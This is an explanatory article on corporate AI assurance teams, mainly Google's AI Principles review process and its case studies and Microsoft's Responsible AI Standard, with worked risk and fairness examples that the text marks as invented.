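# Corporate AI assurance teams and the review of products against published AI principles

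## What is a corporate AI assurance team?

A corporate AI assurance team checks its company's AI products, research projects and customer deals against standards the company has set for itself. These standards are usually AI principles, a short public statement of what the company wants its AI to do and what it refuses to build. Since about 2017, several large technology companies have written such principles and then created teams to apply them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on AI governance in industry, describes this pattern among the better-funded firms.

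The names of these teams vary. The best-documented one is Google's Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded in 2018. Gennai told the software company HubSpot in a blog interview that her staff avoided calling themselves the "ethics" team because people may have different thresholds for what is ethical, and they did not want to imply that colleagues were behaving unethically. The word "assurance" comes from auditing, where it means independent confirmation that things are as they should be. Google used the word in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), which described the need to "scale AI Principles assurance" as generative AI projects multiplied. Employees who check their own employer are not obviously independent, however, so how well the term fits depends on the team's place in the company and what it may decide.

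To do this job, a company needs a published standard, a unit that checks work against it, and a way for findings to reach whoever decides on release. Without the standard, a reviewer has only a personal opinion to set against that of the product team, meaning the engineers, designers and managers who build a product and want to release it. Without the unit, product teams judge their own work. *Google Created a 'Responsible Innovation Team'* (Nextgov, 2018) described Google's change in roughly those terms, with individual programmers and product groups no longer deciding on their own whether a design was ethical. If findings don't reach the person who approves the launch, a product can ship despite a reviewer's valid objection. At Google, findings went from the team to a council of senior executives.

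### Project Maven and the demand for a policy

Companies mostly built these teams under pressure. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) lists bad press, customer criticism, and staff petitions, walkouts and resignations as pressures firms had faced by then. Google faced several of these in a single spring.

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program that used AI to analyze drone video. The contract became public in March 2018, and protest followed immediately, according to The Intercept (2019). Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that Google would never build warfare technology, according to The Washington Times (2018). Fortune (2018) reported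 more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not seek a follow-on contract. Executives did not commit to staying out of other military AI work, according to people who spoke to The Intercept (2018). Google published its AI Principles six days later. The letter had called for a policy and its enforcement, which required staff. In December, Google announced a formal review structure in which the Responsible Innovation team would handle daily operations and initial assessments.

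Work on the principles seems to have begun before the protest. Gennai told Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, that in 2016 her managers wanted a company-wide group on the social benefits of AI, and that she joined the team writing the principles in 2017, before the public knew of the contract. Jana worked for Responsible Innovation, so this is the team's account of its own beginnings. It is consistent with the press reports if the protest sped up, and perhaps reshaped, a text that was already being written. Regulation was another motive, at least later. When Gennai spoke at a Berlin conference in 2024, the biography that re:publica (2024) printed credited her team with preparing Google for AI laws around the world.

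### What Google promised in 2018

The first half of the AI principles that Google published on June 7, 2018 sets out seven objectives for AI applications. The first six are that applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, and uphold high standards of scientific excellence. Under the seventh, Google would make its technology available to others for uses that fit the principles, and would weigh how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, how unique it was, how widely it would be used, and how closely Google was involved.

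The second half names four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks," and would add safety constraints;
- weapons, along with anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone do so;
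- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, took the skeptical view that his headline suggests, and the wording gives him some support. The ban on overall harm works as a balancing test, since it lets a risky project through when Google judges the benefits large enough. The ban on weapons turns on "principal purpose" and on whether a technology "directly" facilitates injury. Does software that picks out objects in drone footage do that? One can argue it either way, which means the text did not clearly settle the very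 case that had set off the protest. (Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.)

### Why principles need interpreters

A corporate AI assurance team mostly turns a company's general AI principles into decisions about particular products. In June 2018 Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. Six months later it called them "intentionally high-level," so that they could adapt as technology and circumstances changed. Both descriptions can be true only if someone decides how the principles apply to each product.

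The first objective, "be socially beneficial," is hard to apply. Google undertook to proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides," but gave no unit for measuring either side and no rule for a product that helps one group at the expense of another. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that an ethics board might read the phrase as forbidding the release of a model that people can easily misuse. That reading is sensible, but another board could decide that the same model's benefits justify releasing it. Google's reviewers also weigh the harm of not launching a product, such as a tool that could help doctors diagnose a disease, so they can also use the principle to justify a faster launch.

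Reviewers had more trouble with the phrase "internationally accepted norms". Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) concedes that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and that "norms" means different things in different cultures and periods. The Responsible Innovation team reviewed the field's ethical standards with Google's human rights staff and Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organization that specializes in business and human rights. They settled on four minimum conditions from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Roughly, the surveillance must serve a proper aim, have a basis in law, be needed for that aim, and intrude no further than the aim justifies.

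Reviewers then worked through three steps. First, they considered the end use, because a camera at home raises different problems from one in a workplace or a public square. Next, they considered whether the user was a government, a company or an individual. Finally, they chose safeguards, such as a contract term requiring face blurring. Circumstances could change the answer. For example, Google said contact tracing by a government might be more acceptable during a pandemic than in normal times. One project reviewed this way was Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land cover from satellite images in near real time. The reviewers concluded that its benefit to environmental research outweighed the potential for harm.

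This careful work gives a vague phrase a meaning specific enough for an outsider to dispute. But Google was still piloting the framework four years after it had published the phrase, and the company chose which experts to ask. In practice, an AI principle means what the company's reviewers have decided it means. Those decisions accumulated at Google, and the company's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares the method to case law, with earlier decisions serving as precedents for later ones.

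### Four neighbors

People easily confuse assurance teams with AI ethics research groups. At Google, the research group was the Center for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology under Marian Croak, which studied fairness and built tools for measuring it. Jana describes a case that involved both groups. Croak's researchers designed the data card, a standard format for documenting what is in a dataset and how it was built. When Google's translation researchers made a dataset for studying gender bias, Gennai's assurance team checked it against the AI Principles and recommended that they publish a data card with it.

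A red team attacks a system to find its faults, for example by trying to make an image generator produce something violent or sexual. It might find that the generator does so one time in a thousand. The reviewers then decide whether that rate is tolerable under the company's principles. Testers and reviewers can belong to the same team, as they did at Google, where a central team included both the fairness testers, ProFair, and the AI Principles reviewers.

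An outside advisory council brings in academics, former officials and other people who do not work for the company. They have less to fear from its managers than employees do, but they also have less information. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board must rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share, while an internal one has some access by default. Councils can also be fragile. Google dissolved its own within ten days of forming it, as TechRadar reported in *Google dissolves AI ethics council*.

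Internal audit is harder to distinguish from an assurance team because writers on AI use the term in two ways. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes "internal audits" that test a model against the company's declared AI principles before deployment, which is nearly what an assurance team does. In corporate governance, though, internal audit is a specific department with a specific reporting line, and an assurance team is not part of it.

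### The three lines model

The usual way to draw that distinction is the three lines model, which banks and many other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. In *The Three Lines Model* the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, assigns the roles as follows.

In the IIA's Three Lines Model, the first line is the people who make and deliver the product, who own its risks and have to manage them. The second line is specialists in areas such as law, compliance and security, who help, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the first two are doing their jobs and is accountable to the company's governing body, usually the board of directors. The first two lines are part of management, and only the third is independent of it. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims,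 2026), the IIA revised the model in July 2026 and kept this core structure.

An AI assurance team normally sits in the second line. The IIA lists "acceptable ethical behavior" among the subjects that second-line specialists cover, next to compliance with laws and regulations. Google's arrangement fits this well. Its product teams built and launched products, its Responsible Innovation team reviewed them, and in 2022 the company moved that team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity.

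The fit with the three lines of defense model is an outsider's description, however. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) found no sign in the big technology companies' public filings that they had adopted the model, though all of them seemed to have an internal audit department. He also doubted that ethics, safety or policy teams should take on second-line duties. Their members rarely think of themselves as risk managers, and a new AI-specific unit can blur who is responsible, so he preferred to expand the existing risk department's role. Google's 2022 move went partway toward this.

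A team in the second line also has that line's known weaknesses, several of which Schuett draws from the literature on banking. Second-line staff can be so close to the people who make the profits that they adopt their appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge the engineers, and they may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Despite the model's popularity, Schuett found no high-quality studies that tested whether it reduces risk. The model is useful for setting out who does what, but it is not evidence that an assurance team makes products safer.

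### Advice, approval and veto

Two teams with the same principles and the same place on the organization chart can have very different power. A team that only advises reports its findings, and the product team or an executive decides what to do about them. If the company requires the team's approval, the product cannot launch without a signature, so an unanswered question can delay it even if nobody has refused it. A team with a veto can refuse a launch and have that refusal stand. If an executive can sign in the team's place, the team's review is still a step in the launch process, but the team does not have a veto.

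Google has described its reviewers' power in more than one way. In the one-page summary, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application, and the executive council decides cases that might affect several products. In the 2022 report, reviewers provide "launch guidance," which may be approval, approval with recommendations, or a request for more thorough rework. Most reviews that year ended in approval on the condition that the product team apply the reviewers' suggestions. This power goes beyond advice, but it amounts to a veto only if a refusal would hold against a senior executive who wanted the launch. The one-page summary does not specify whether it would.

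Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, because the board is part of the company it would have to bind. The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, whose power covers decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Other boards and assurance teams depend on executives keeping their word, or on threats such as resignation and bad publicity. Threats of that kind ended Google's work on Project Maven.

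Giving the team more power also makes it less like an auditor. The IIA observes that second-line staff who advise and monitor do something close to an auditor's work, but that once they set limits and make decisions about risk, they are "in the kitchen making sausages." A team that can stop a launch shares responsibility for every launch it allows, so somebody else has to check the team.

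## How did Google review projects against its AI Principles?

Most of what outsiders know about how Google reviewed AI projects between 2018 and 2023 comes from the company's own annual reports, blog posts and slides. These are detailed, but Google chose which cases to include, and its description of the procedure changed from year to year. Google (2024) then described a different process, with phases for research, design, governance and sharing.

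### The three tiers

In December 2018 Google announced that three groups would review projects. The Responsible Innovation team made the first assessments. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies and uses. A council of senior executives decided the most difficult cases, including any that would affect several products.

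According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the senior experts gave advice case by case and also had the authority to decide on launches. Google did not explain what happened when one of them had a stake in the product under review.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* still describes three tiers, but they are different ones, and the senior experts no longer form a tier of their own. The first tier is the product teams, which have their own specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse of a product). The second contains the Responsible Innovation team and the separate review committees of some product areas. The third is the executive council, now called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives.

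This structure differs from the three lines model in its top tier, where Google had executives in place of independent auditors. Those executives were also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

The central team began with half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021, hundreds of people across dozens of teams took some part in the work. Google's mid-2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* reported that more than 200 people worked full-time on putting responsible AI practices into effect. That figure covers the whole company, so most of them were probably not reviewers.

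### From request to decision

Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or idea. The central team also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Google mostly encouraged teams to apply for review, and a team with a smaller question could go to office hours instead. A risky project could therefore miss review if its own team saw no problem and the central team didn't notice it. By contrast, a separate Privacy Advisory Council looked at every project for privacy issues.

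Google tightened its review requirements for generative AI. In 2021 the ATRC let research on large language models continue "cautiously" but required a full AI Principles review before any could launch. By 2023 the company was reviewing all its generative AI projects.

Once a project entered review, reviewers analyzed who might benefit from it and who might be hurt. In the first six months, they considered how large, severe and likely the best and worst outcomes were. Google's accounts differ on which principles reviewers applied. According to the 2019 report, they assess every project against the full set, but according to the company's one-page summary, they begin by identifying the relevant ones. The second method is faster, but reviewers have to guess where the harm might lie before looking for it.

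Reviewers also searched earlier cases for precedents and consulted colleagues in security, privacy and fairness. For some questions they used outside references, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The last two rate countries, so they were presumably most useful for deals where the customer's location mattered.

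Google's documents differ on what came next. In the one-page summary, reviewers decide whether to pursue the project and then recommend tests and safeguards. In Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry, the product team runs technical tests and changes its design on the reviewers' advice before the central team or the executive council decides. The 2020 report has the same order, which is probably closer to what happened. It describes reviewers and project teams working out fixes together over several rounds, after which leaders approved the fixes and the team added them to its development plan.

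If a team changes its product before the verdict, reviewers will seldom need to refuse anything. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a high approval rate alone whether the reviewers made many products safer or asked for very little.

The mid-2022 blog post lists the same possible outcomes as that year's annual report, except that it has "non-approval" where the report has rework, which may be a gentler name for the same thing. One common condition for approval was fairness testing with people from varied backgrounds. Another was a data card or a model card (a short public document on what a model is for and how well it performs). The number of reviews that led to such a card rose 68% in a year. A card is fairly easy for a product team to provide, though, since the team can use it to warn later users about a bias in the data without removing the bias.

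### How one speech paper became a policy

Google's handling of text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, shows how a single review could grow into a company-wide rule. It began in the first year of the AI Principles, when an academic paper from a Google research group described a system that could learn a new person's voice from much less data than earlier systems needed.

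Reviewers saw a benefit for people who lose their voices through illness or throat surgery. They also saw that the technology could be used to impersonate others or open voice-activated locks, and they asked whether it copied voices of some ages, accents or genders more easily than others. They concluded that the danger was limited because the system needed better recordings than a random clip from the internet would supply, and listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real one. Google published the paper but decided not to release the models or the code for building them from arbitrary recordings.

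More text-to-speech projects followed, and reviewers escalated several to the executive council because so many products could use the technology. Under the resulting policy, which Google described in July 2020, products could include synthetic speech if users consented and the device itself had privacy and security protections, but teams could not open-source the models. Google's cloud speech service and Google Lens, an app that identifies what a camera sees, then followed this policy.

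Google also reviewed research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Early in 2020, a Google researcher and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found five ways to fool a deepfake detector. Publishing them could help forgers, but it could also help people build better detectors. As in the speech case, the reviewers approved a paper describing the technique but withheld the working model. Google has not disclosed whether they relied on that case.

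The central team kept such cases in a library so that reviewers in different parts of the company would decide similar questions the same way. Some were fictional scenarios about future problems, written by employees on a six-month ethics fellowship. Google wrote in 2022 that reviewers used these as references alongside real decisions.

Google's library of past cases resembled case law only in part. Courts publish their judgments and the losing side can appeal, but Google's library was internal, and the people a product might harm took no part in the review unless someone consulted them. The facts behind a decision can also go out of date. The original speech decision depended on listeners being able to tell a real voice from a synthetic one, and a better system could change that within a year or two. Google said, however, that reviewers regularly revisited old cases.

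Precedents did not bind later reviews very tightly. *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) advised other companies against writing an ethics checklist. Frey, a director in Google's cloud AI business, had tried to write one and decided it was impossible, because the right answer depends on how the technology, the data and the use combine, and no two combinations are the same. The advice is sensible, but it also means a product team can nearly always argue that its case is different.

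### Putting numbers on risk

In 2022 the central team adopted an updated risk assessment framework, a common method for identifying and measuring ethical risks, matching them with safeguards and setting clearer standards for how much risk was acceptable. Google defined risk as a function of the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Written as a formula:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

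Google's reviewers used a formula with three terms, magnitude, likelihood and frequency, to consider a project's inherent risk, which is its risk before counting safeguards. Magnitude is how badly the harm affects people. Google did not define the other two terms separately, but likelihood is presumably the chance that the harm occurs, and frequency how often it recurs if it does. Considering inherent risk helped reviewers decide which projects needed attention first, since a team can't lower that risk by promising a filter it has not built.

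Google published no scale for magnitude and no cut-off for acceptable risk. Its reviewers may have treated the formula more as a prompt for questions than as arithmetic. Still, an example with numbers shows what such a formula can settle. Suppose that a team wants to launch an app that rewrites hospital letters in plain language. Reviewers rate magnitude from 1 to 10 and likelihood from 0 to 1, and they estimate frequency as the number of cases a year. **Every number here is invented.**

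| Harm | Magnitude | Likelihood | Frequency | Inherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app leaves out a drug warning | 9 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 |
| The app confuses readers who are not fluent in English | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | | | | 54 |

Now the team adds a check that catches nine out of ten missing warnings. This reduces the frequency of the first harm from 10 to 1, its score from 18 to 1.8, and the total to 37.8. Risk managers call this remaining total the residual risk.

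Google's reviewers also weighed the harm of not launching. Suppose patients without the app misread their letters ten times a year, and reviewers give this harm a magnitude of 5 and a likelihood of 1. Not launching then scores 50, which is less than the app's inherent risk of 54 but more than its residual risk of 37.8, so this comparison changes the decision from refusal to approval.

This answer can change easily. Before a launch nobody has good data on likelihood, and if the chance of missing warnings is 0.5 instead of 0.2, that harm scores 45 and becomes the more urgent of the two. The magnitude scale matters even more, because a scale from 1 to 10 can't rate the worst harm as more than ten times as bad as the mildest. If a missed drug warning is a hundred times as bad as a confusing sentence, its magnitude should be 200. It then scores 40 even with the check in place, the total rises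 to 76, and the reviewers should refuse the app.

The score for not launching is just as uncertain, because it assumes that patients have no other help. If a rival app already prevents half of their mistakes, the score drops from 50 to 25, and the reviewers should again say no, even though the app itself hasn't changed. Much of the evidence on benefits also tends to come from the product team, which wants to launch.

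Adding up the scores into a single total hides who bears each harm. In the example, readers who aren't fluent in English suffer all the confusion, while fluent readers may get most of the benefit. Google's second principle, on unfair bias, addresses this kind of outcome. Frey had already written in 2020 that alignment with the principles was often "unquantifiable, subjective, culturally relative and impossible to pin down." The formula is most useful for making reviewers state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

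### A list of harms to look for

Google paired the framework with a harms taxonomy, an organized list of the ways AI systems hurt people, because reviewers can only score harms they have thought of. The company based the taxonomy on a survey of published research and on hundreds of analyses from its own reviews.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, published what appears to be the research half of this work. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google. They collected 172 papers and frameworks, coded every harm that these described, and sorted the results into five groups:

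- representational harms, such as images that demean or stereotype a group;
- allocative harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly;
- quality-of-service harms, in which a product works worse for some people because of who they are;
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment or violence that the technology makes easier;
- societal harms, such as deeper social and economic inequality.

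Shelby and colleagues read widely, but their search terms shaped what they found. They searched for "representational harm" and "allocative harm" by name because these ideas had dominated the machine learning literature since 2017, so both predictably became major categories. They acknowledge the general problem that a taxonomy draws attention to some issues over others.

The categories also overlap. About 80% of the papers described more than one type of harm. If an image generator draws nearly all doctors as men, a reviewer could list that as a representational harm, a quality-of-service harm or both. Listing it as both would double its weight in a scoring system.

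### Surveillance and the Dynamic World review

Google wanted more specific guidance for some subjects than a general list of harms. Reviews and consultations on surveillance, synthetic media and affective technology (systems that detect or respond to emotion) increased in 2021, and the company began piloting frameworks to make decisions faster and more consistent. Reviewers using the surveillance framework looked at the end use and the user before choosing safeguards. When considering end use, they distinguished between watching particular targets and watching everyone, and between collecting video, audio and other data.

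Google divided the choice of safeguards into three parts, which it called prevent, mitigate and track. To prevent misuse, a team could write limits into the customer's contract or block similar uses that are known to violate human rights. To mitigate the remaining harm, the team could test for bias and train the people who would operate the system. Tracking meant checking after launch whether customers were using the technology as intended, possibly with the help of an independent organization. This went beyond an ordinary launch review, because a harmless surveillance tool can become dangerous when someone else uses it.

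The review of Dynamic World, a land-cover dataset, shows how hard it can be to choose safeguards that fit together. Its 10-meter resolution is far too coarse to show a person, but according to Google's case study *Dynamic World*, the project team worried that someone might use the data to pick out places for deforestation, mining or land seizure. The team requested a review in April 2021.

As a safeguard, users had to register for Google Earth Engine, the platform that hosts the dataset, and accept its limits on commercial use. But the team also wanted open science, so it made the data freely available and released the model under a license that lets almost anyone reuse it. Anyone Google turned away from Earth Engine could still get the model elsewhere. Reviewers of text-to-speech, by contrast, had withheld the models. The difference is defensible if land-cover maps do much more good than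 harm, but in that case the registration requirement added little protection.

After the review, the team asked Business for Social Responsibility, the human rights organization that had helped with the framework, to check the safeguards. Google launched the dataset on June 9, 2022, fourteen months after the request. The company did not say how much of that time the review took.

### Parti and Imagen

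The most detailed case Google published concerns Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from written descriptions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* introduced Imagen in May 2022, and *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* introduced Parti a month later.

AI Principles reviewers saw that a model able to generate any picture of a person could generate deepfakes, pornography, scenes of violence and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked its image models from generating people during early testing, even for its own employees. The employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' image generators could generate people.

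To find a narrower rule, the researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic images of faces and tested whether existing software for recognizing faces could pick out the photorealistic ones, meaning those that might belong to or resemble a real person. Google reported that one existing face classifier worked well on generated images. The company relaxed the ban to allow images of people that contained no photorealistic faces, such as a cartoon of a nurse.

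In this case, the review led to an experiment that produced a better rule. Google did not publish the classifier's error rate, however, and even a 1% miss rate would have let through 200 of the 20,000 photorealistic faces. The new rule also dealt mainly with deepfakes, although Google acknowledged that a model can stereotype people just as easily in a cartoon.

Google did not release Imagen to the public at that time, for reasons the researchers gave in their paper. They had trained the model on about 460 million internal image-caption pairs and about 400 million more from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web. An outside audit of that dataset had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and show professions in line with Western gender stereotypes.

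Imagen was also worse at generating pictures of people than of other subjects. Raters who compared its pictures with real photographs judged Imagen's more realistic about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when the researchers left out pictures of people. If raters could not tell the difference, the figure would be 50%.

Reviewers clearly influenced the ban on generating people, but an outsider can't separate their influence on the decision not to release Imagen from the researchers' own judgment. Google's 2022 report presented that decision as the outcome of an AI Principles case. But the reasons it gives repeat the researchers' paper from May, in places almost word for word, and in the paper the researchers describe the decision as their own. They also thank colleagues for help with responsible AI practices, so the researchers and reviewers may well have reached the decision together.

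Google's position also changed. In 2021 Google reported that reviewers had decided against releasing models that generated photorealistic faces because of the risk of deepfakes. In 2023 Google weighed the same risk against the benefit to small businesses and creators who want high-quality pictures, and agreed to make image generation available with strict testing and filters. Better safeguards may explain part of the change. Competition may also explain part of it, because not launching looks more harmful once customers can get a similar product elsewhere.

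### Separate reviews in Cloud, Health and hardware

The central team reviewed some projects, and Google Cloud, which sells computing services and AI to other organizations, set up two review processes of its own. In one, a committee reviewed products in development. It assessed each product's benefits and harms under each of the AI Principles, discussed them in a live meeting, and produced a plan for bringing the product into line with the principles. Frey wrote that the committee's members ranged from junior employees to senior executives, and that several had backgrounds in social science, philosophy or ethics.

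The second committee, made up of four senior executives, reviewed early deals in which Google would build custom AI for a customer. All four had to agree on every decision, so any member could block a deal at that level, which is a stronger check than a majority vote. If they could not agree, the case could be escalated. Over several years, the two committees turned down a number of products and deals, including work on scoring people's creditworthiness.

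The deal committee reviewed only custom work. Sales of Cloud's standard AI products did not need a deal review because the other committee had already examined the products. This saved a lot of time, but a product review happens before anyone knows who the customers will be, and reviewers using the surveillance framework treated the user's identity as one of the main things to examine.

Google created its Health Ethics Committee in 2020 to decide questions about health products and research. Its members included specialists in bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy and business. A year later the company added an informal Health Ethics Cafe, where any employee could discuss a problem at any stage of a project. The most difficult cases went on to the committee. The committee also set a policy for winding down Google's Covid-19 mobility reports, which showed changes in people's movements,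 if the quality of the data declined.

In 2022 Google added a dedicated review process for consumer hardware. Members of the central review team took part in Cloud's reviews to keep decisions consistent. Specialist committees know their products better than a central team can, but their members also work more closely with the people who want to sell those products.

### What the review counts leave out

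Google regularly published the number of reviews, though rarely as an exact figure.

| Period | Google's count |
|---|---|
| First six months, to December 2018 | More than 100 |
| First year, to mid-2019 | "Hundreds" of projects |
| From the 2019 report to the 2020 report | "Hundreds" of projects |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" by the central team |
| 2023 | More than 500 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the mid-2022 blog post, in which Google mentioned "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Google said that the 2023 total was more than double the previous year's, so the 2022 total was probably around 250. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, which would require an average of more than 550 reviews a year from the start of 2019 to mid-2022. Google did not explain the larger figure, which may include informal consultations or the work of the product areas' own committees.

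A single project could also go through several reviews. LaMDA, a language model that Google built for conversation, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. Reviewers were concerned about fairness, false statements, and users mistaking the model for a human. Some reviews covered particular uses of the model, such as AI Test Kitchen, a website where people outside Google could try experimental applications. The ATRC reviewed LaMDA twice more in 2022 and decided to put testing and safeguards ahead of a quick release. That priority came under pressure when Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023.

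LaMDA's eleven reviews might mean that it received unusually close attention, or only that Google used it in many places. The annual totals are also hard to interpret. They rose to more than 500 in 2023, about two every working day, as Google put generative AI into many more products and reviewed all such projects. Each review counts as one, though some took months and others could have been brief checks of a small feature.

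Google gave the totals without saying how many AI projects it launched in the same year, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the reviewers saw. In 2018 it said that most cases had aligned with the principles, that it had modified some, and that it had held back a small number. It did not give figures for those groups, and the later totals do not separate refusals from approvals. They also do not show how many product teams met the reviewers' conditions, or how often a product that passed review later caused a harm the reviewers had considered.

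## How do Microsoft, IBM and other companies organise the same work?

Google's reviews usually began when somebody asked for one. Microsoft instead applies a rulebook to every AI system it builds, and reviews more closely those that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. IBM takes difficult cases to a board of leaders from across the company. As with Google, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft and IBM also sell AI governance tools, which gives them a commercial reason to describe their own practice favorably.

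### From six principles to a rulebook

Microsoft formally adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. On their own, these are even less specific than Google's. The company turned them into rules in its Responsible AI Standard, which it first wrote in 2019. The second version, which Microsoft (2022) published, expands the six principles into 17 goals. Most goals have numbered requirements that product teams must meet and document. For privacy, security and accessibility, teams follow separate company policies.

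One of the fairness principle's three goals is that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. The team first lists the groups that might get worse service and checks whether its data includes them. It must then set a target for the maximum performance gap between groups, and it can also set a minimum level of performance for every group. If the system misses a target in testing, the team has to reconsider the data and the design.

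Suppose a team building speech recognition wants at least 90% accuracy for every group and a gap of no more than 3 percentage points between groups. (These numbers are invented.) In tests, the system gets 97% of words right for native speakers and 92% for second-language speakers. Both groups clear the minimum, but the gap is 5 points, so the team must try to reduce it. If the team can't, it records any "justifiable factors" that explain the gap, such as background noise, and tells customers about the gap. The fairness requirements do not forbid a launch at that point.

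The Standard is therefore quite precise about the steps and lets the product team set the pass mark. This is hard to avoid, since no single number would suit both speech recognition and software that ranks job applicants. But a team that expects poor results has an incentive to set a lenient pass mark, so someone has to check for this.

Another goal, "fit for purpose," covers a problem that fairness tests can miss. A smile detector might work equally well for everyone and still be useless for measuring happiness, because people smile for many reasons. In a guide for product teams, Microsoft (2022) uses smiling as an example of an output that does not realistically represent emotion. When it introduced the Standard, Microsoft (2022) explained that it had also decided to examine every system that is supposed to infer people's emotional states. A team building such a system has to show early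 that its output measures what it is meant to measure.

Every AI system also needs an Impact Assessment, a form in which the team describes the system's purpose, the people it could affect and the harms it might cause. Under the Microsoft Standard of 2022, reviewers must approve the form before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Because the form is compulsory, a risky project is less likely to escape attention because nobody thought to ask for a review, which could happen at Google. A team can still fill out the form carelessly.

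### What the Office of Responsible AI does

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's AI rules and runs its most demanding reviews. It looks for gaps in the rules by following new laws, incidents, product plans and red-teaming results. When it finds one, it drafts a policy with researchers, engineers and lawyers, while a separate engineering team prepares the tools and technical instructions, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The Office also advises product teams on their legal obligations.

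Responsible AI Champs, employees inside the product groups who help colleagues apply the Standard, do much of the everyday work. Each group also has a division lead, who runs the process, and a corporate vice president, who is accountable for whether the group follows the rules. These vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Staff also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors.

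In the three lines model, the Champs belong to the first line and the Office to the second. The vice presidents can change a schedule or a budget when a product needs more safety work, which specialists in a central office usually can't do. But the vice presidents also answer for their groups' business results, so they have reasons to be lenient with their own products.

### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

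Reviewers at Microsoft assess what people might do with a system as well as how it works. In Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company distinguishes three kinds of use that call for caution:

- restricted uses, for which the Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits, usually on development or deployment;
- sensitive uses, which could significantly affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and which teams must report to the Office;
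- unsupported uses, which are foreseeable but which the team did not design or evaluate the system for, or which Microsoft recommends that customers avoid.

One use can fall into several of these categories. The Microsoft guide works through an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. The team intends hospitals to use it for allocating beds and scheduling nurses. It foresees that an insurer might use the predictions to refuse payment for longer stays, or that a hospital might deny treatment when it expects to be full. The team has not designed or tested the system for either purpose, so both are unsupported. The team also lists one misuse: hospital staff hacking the system to change nurses' shifts. None of these uses is restricted, but the team concludes that all five are sensitive and submits the system for review.

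In the same exercise, the team finds a less obvious harm in the system's intended use. Patients with low incomes may have gone home early because they couldn't afford to stay. A system trained on their records could predict short stays for similar patients and make it harder for them to get a bed. The team responds by comparing predictions and bed allocation across income groups and changing the design if it finds a disparity.

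Microsoft can label a use unsupported in its documentation, but the insurer can ignore the warning. A restriction is stronger. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft created new restricted uses to stop its own teams from building or deploying systems for those practices, and it banned social scoring in its code of conduct for business customers.

Microsoft requires a Sensitive Uses review if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system meets at least one of three criteria:

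- it could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets priority for healthcare;
- it could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm might if it failed;
- it could restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition might if they made people afraid to assemble in public.

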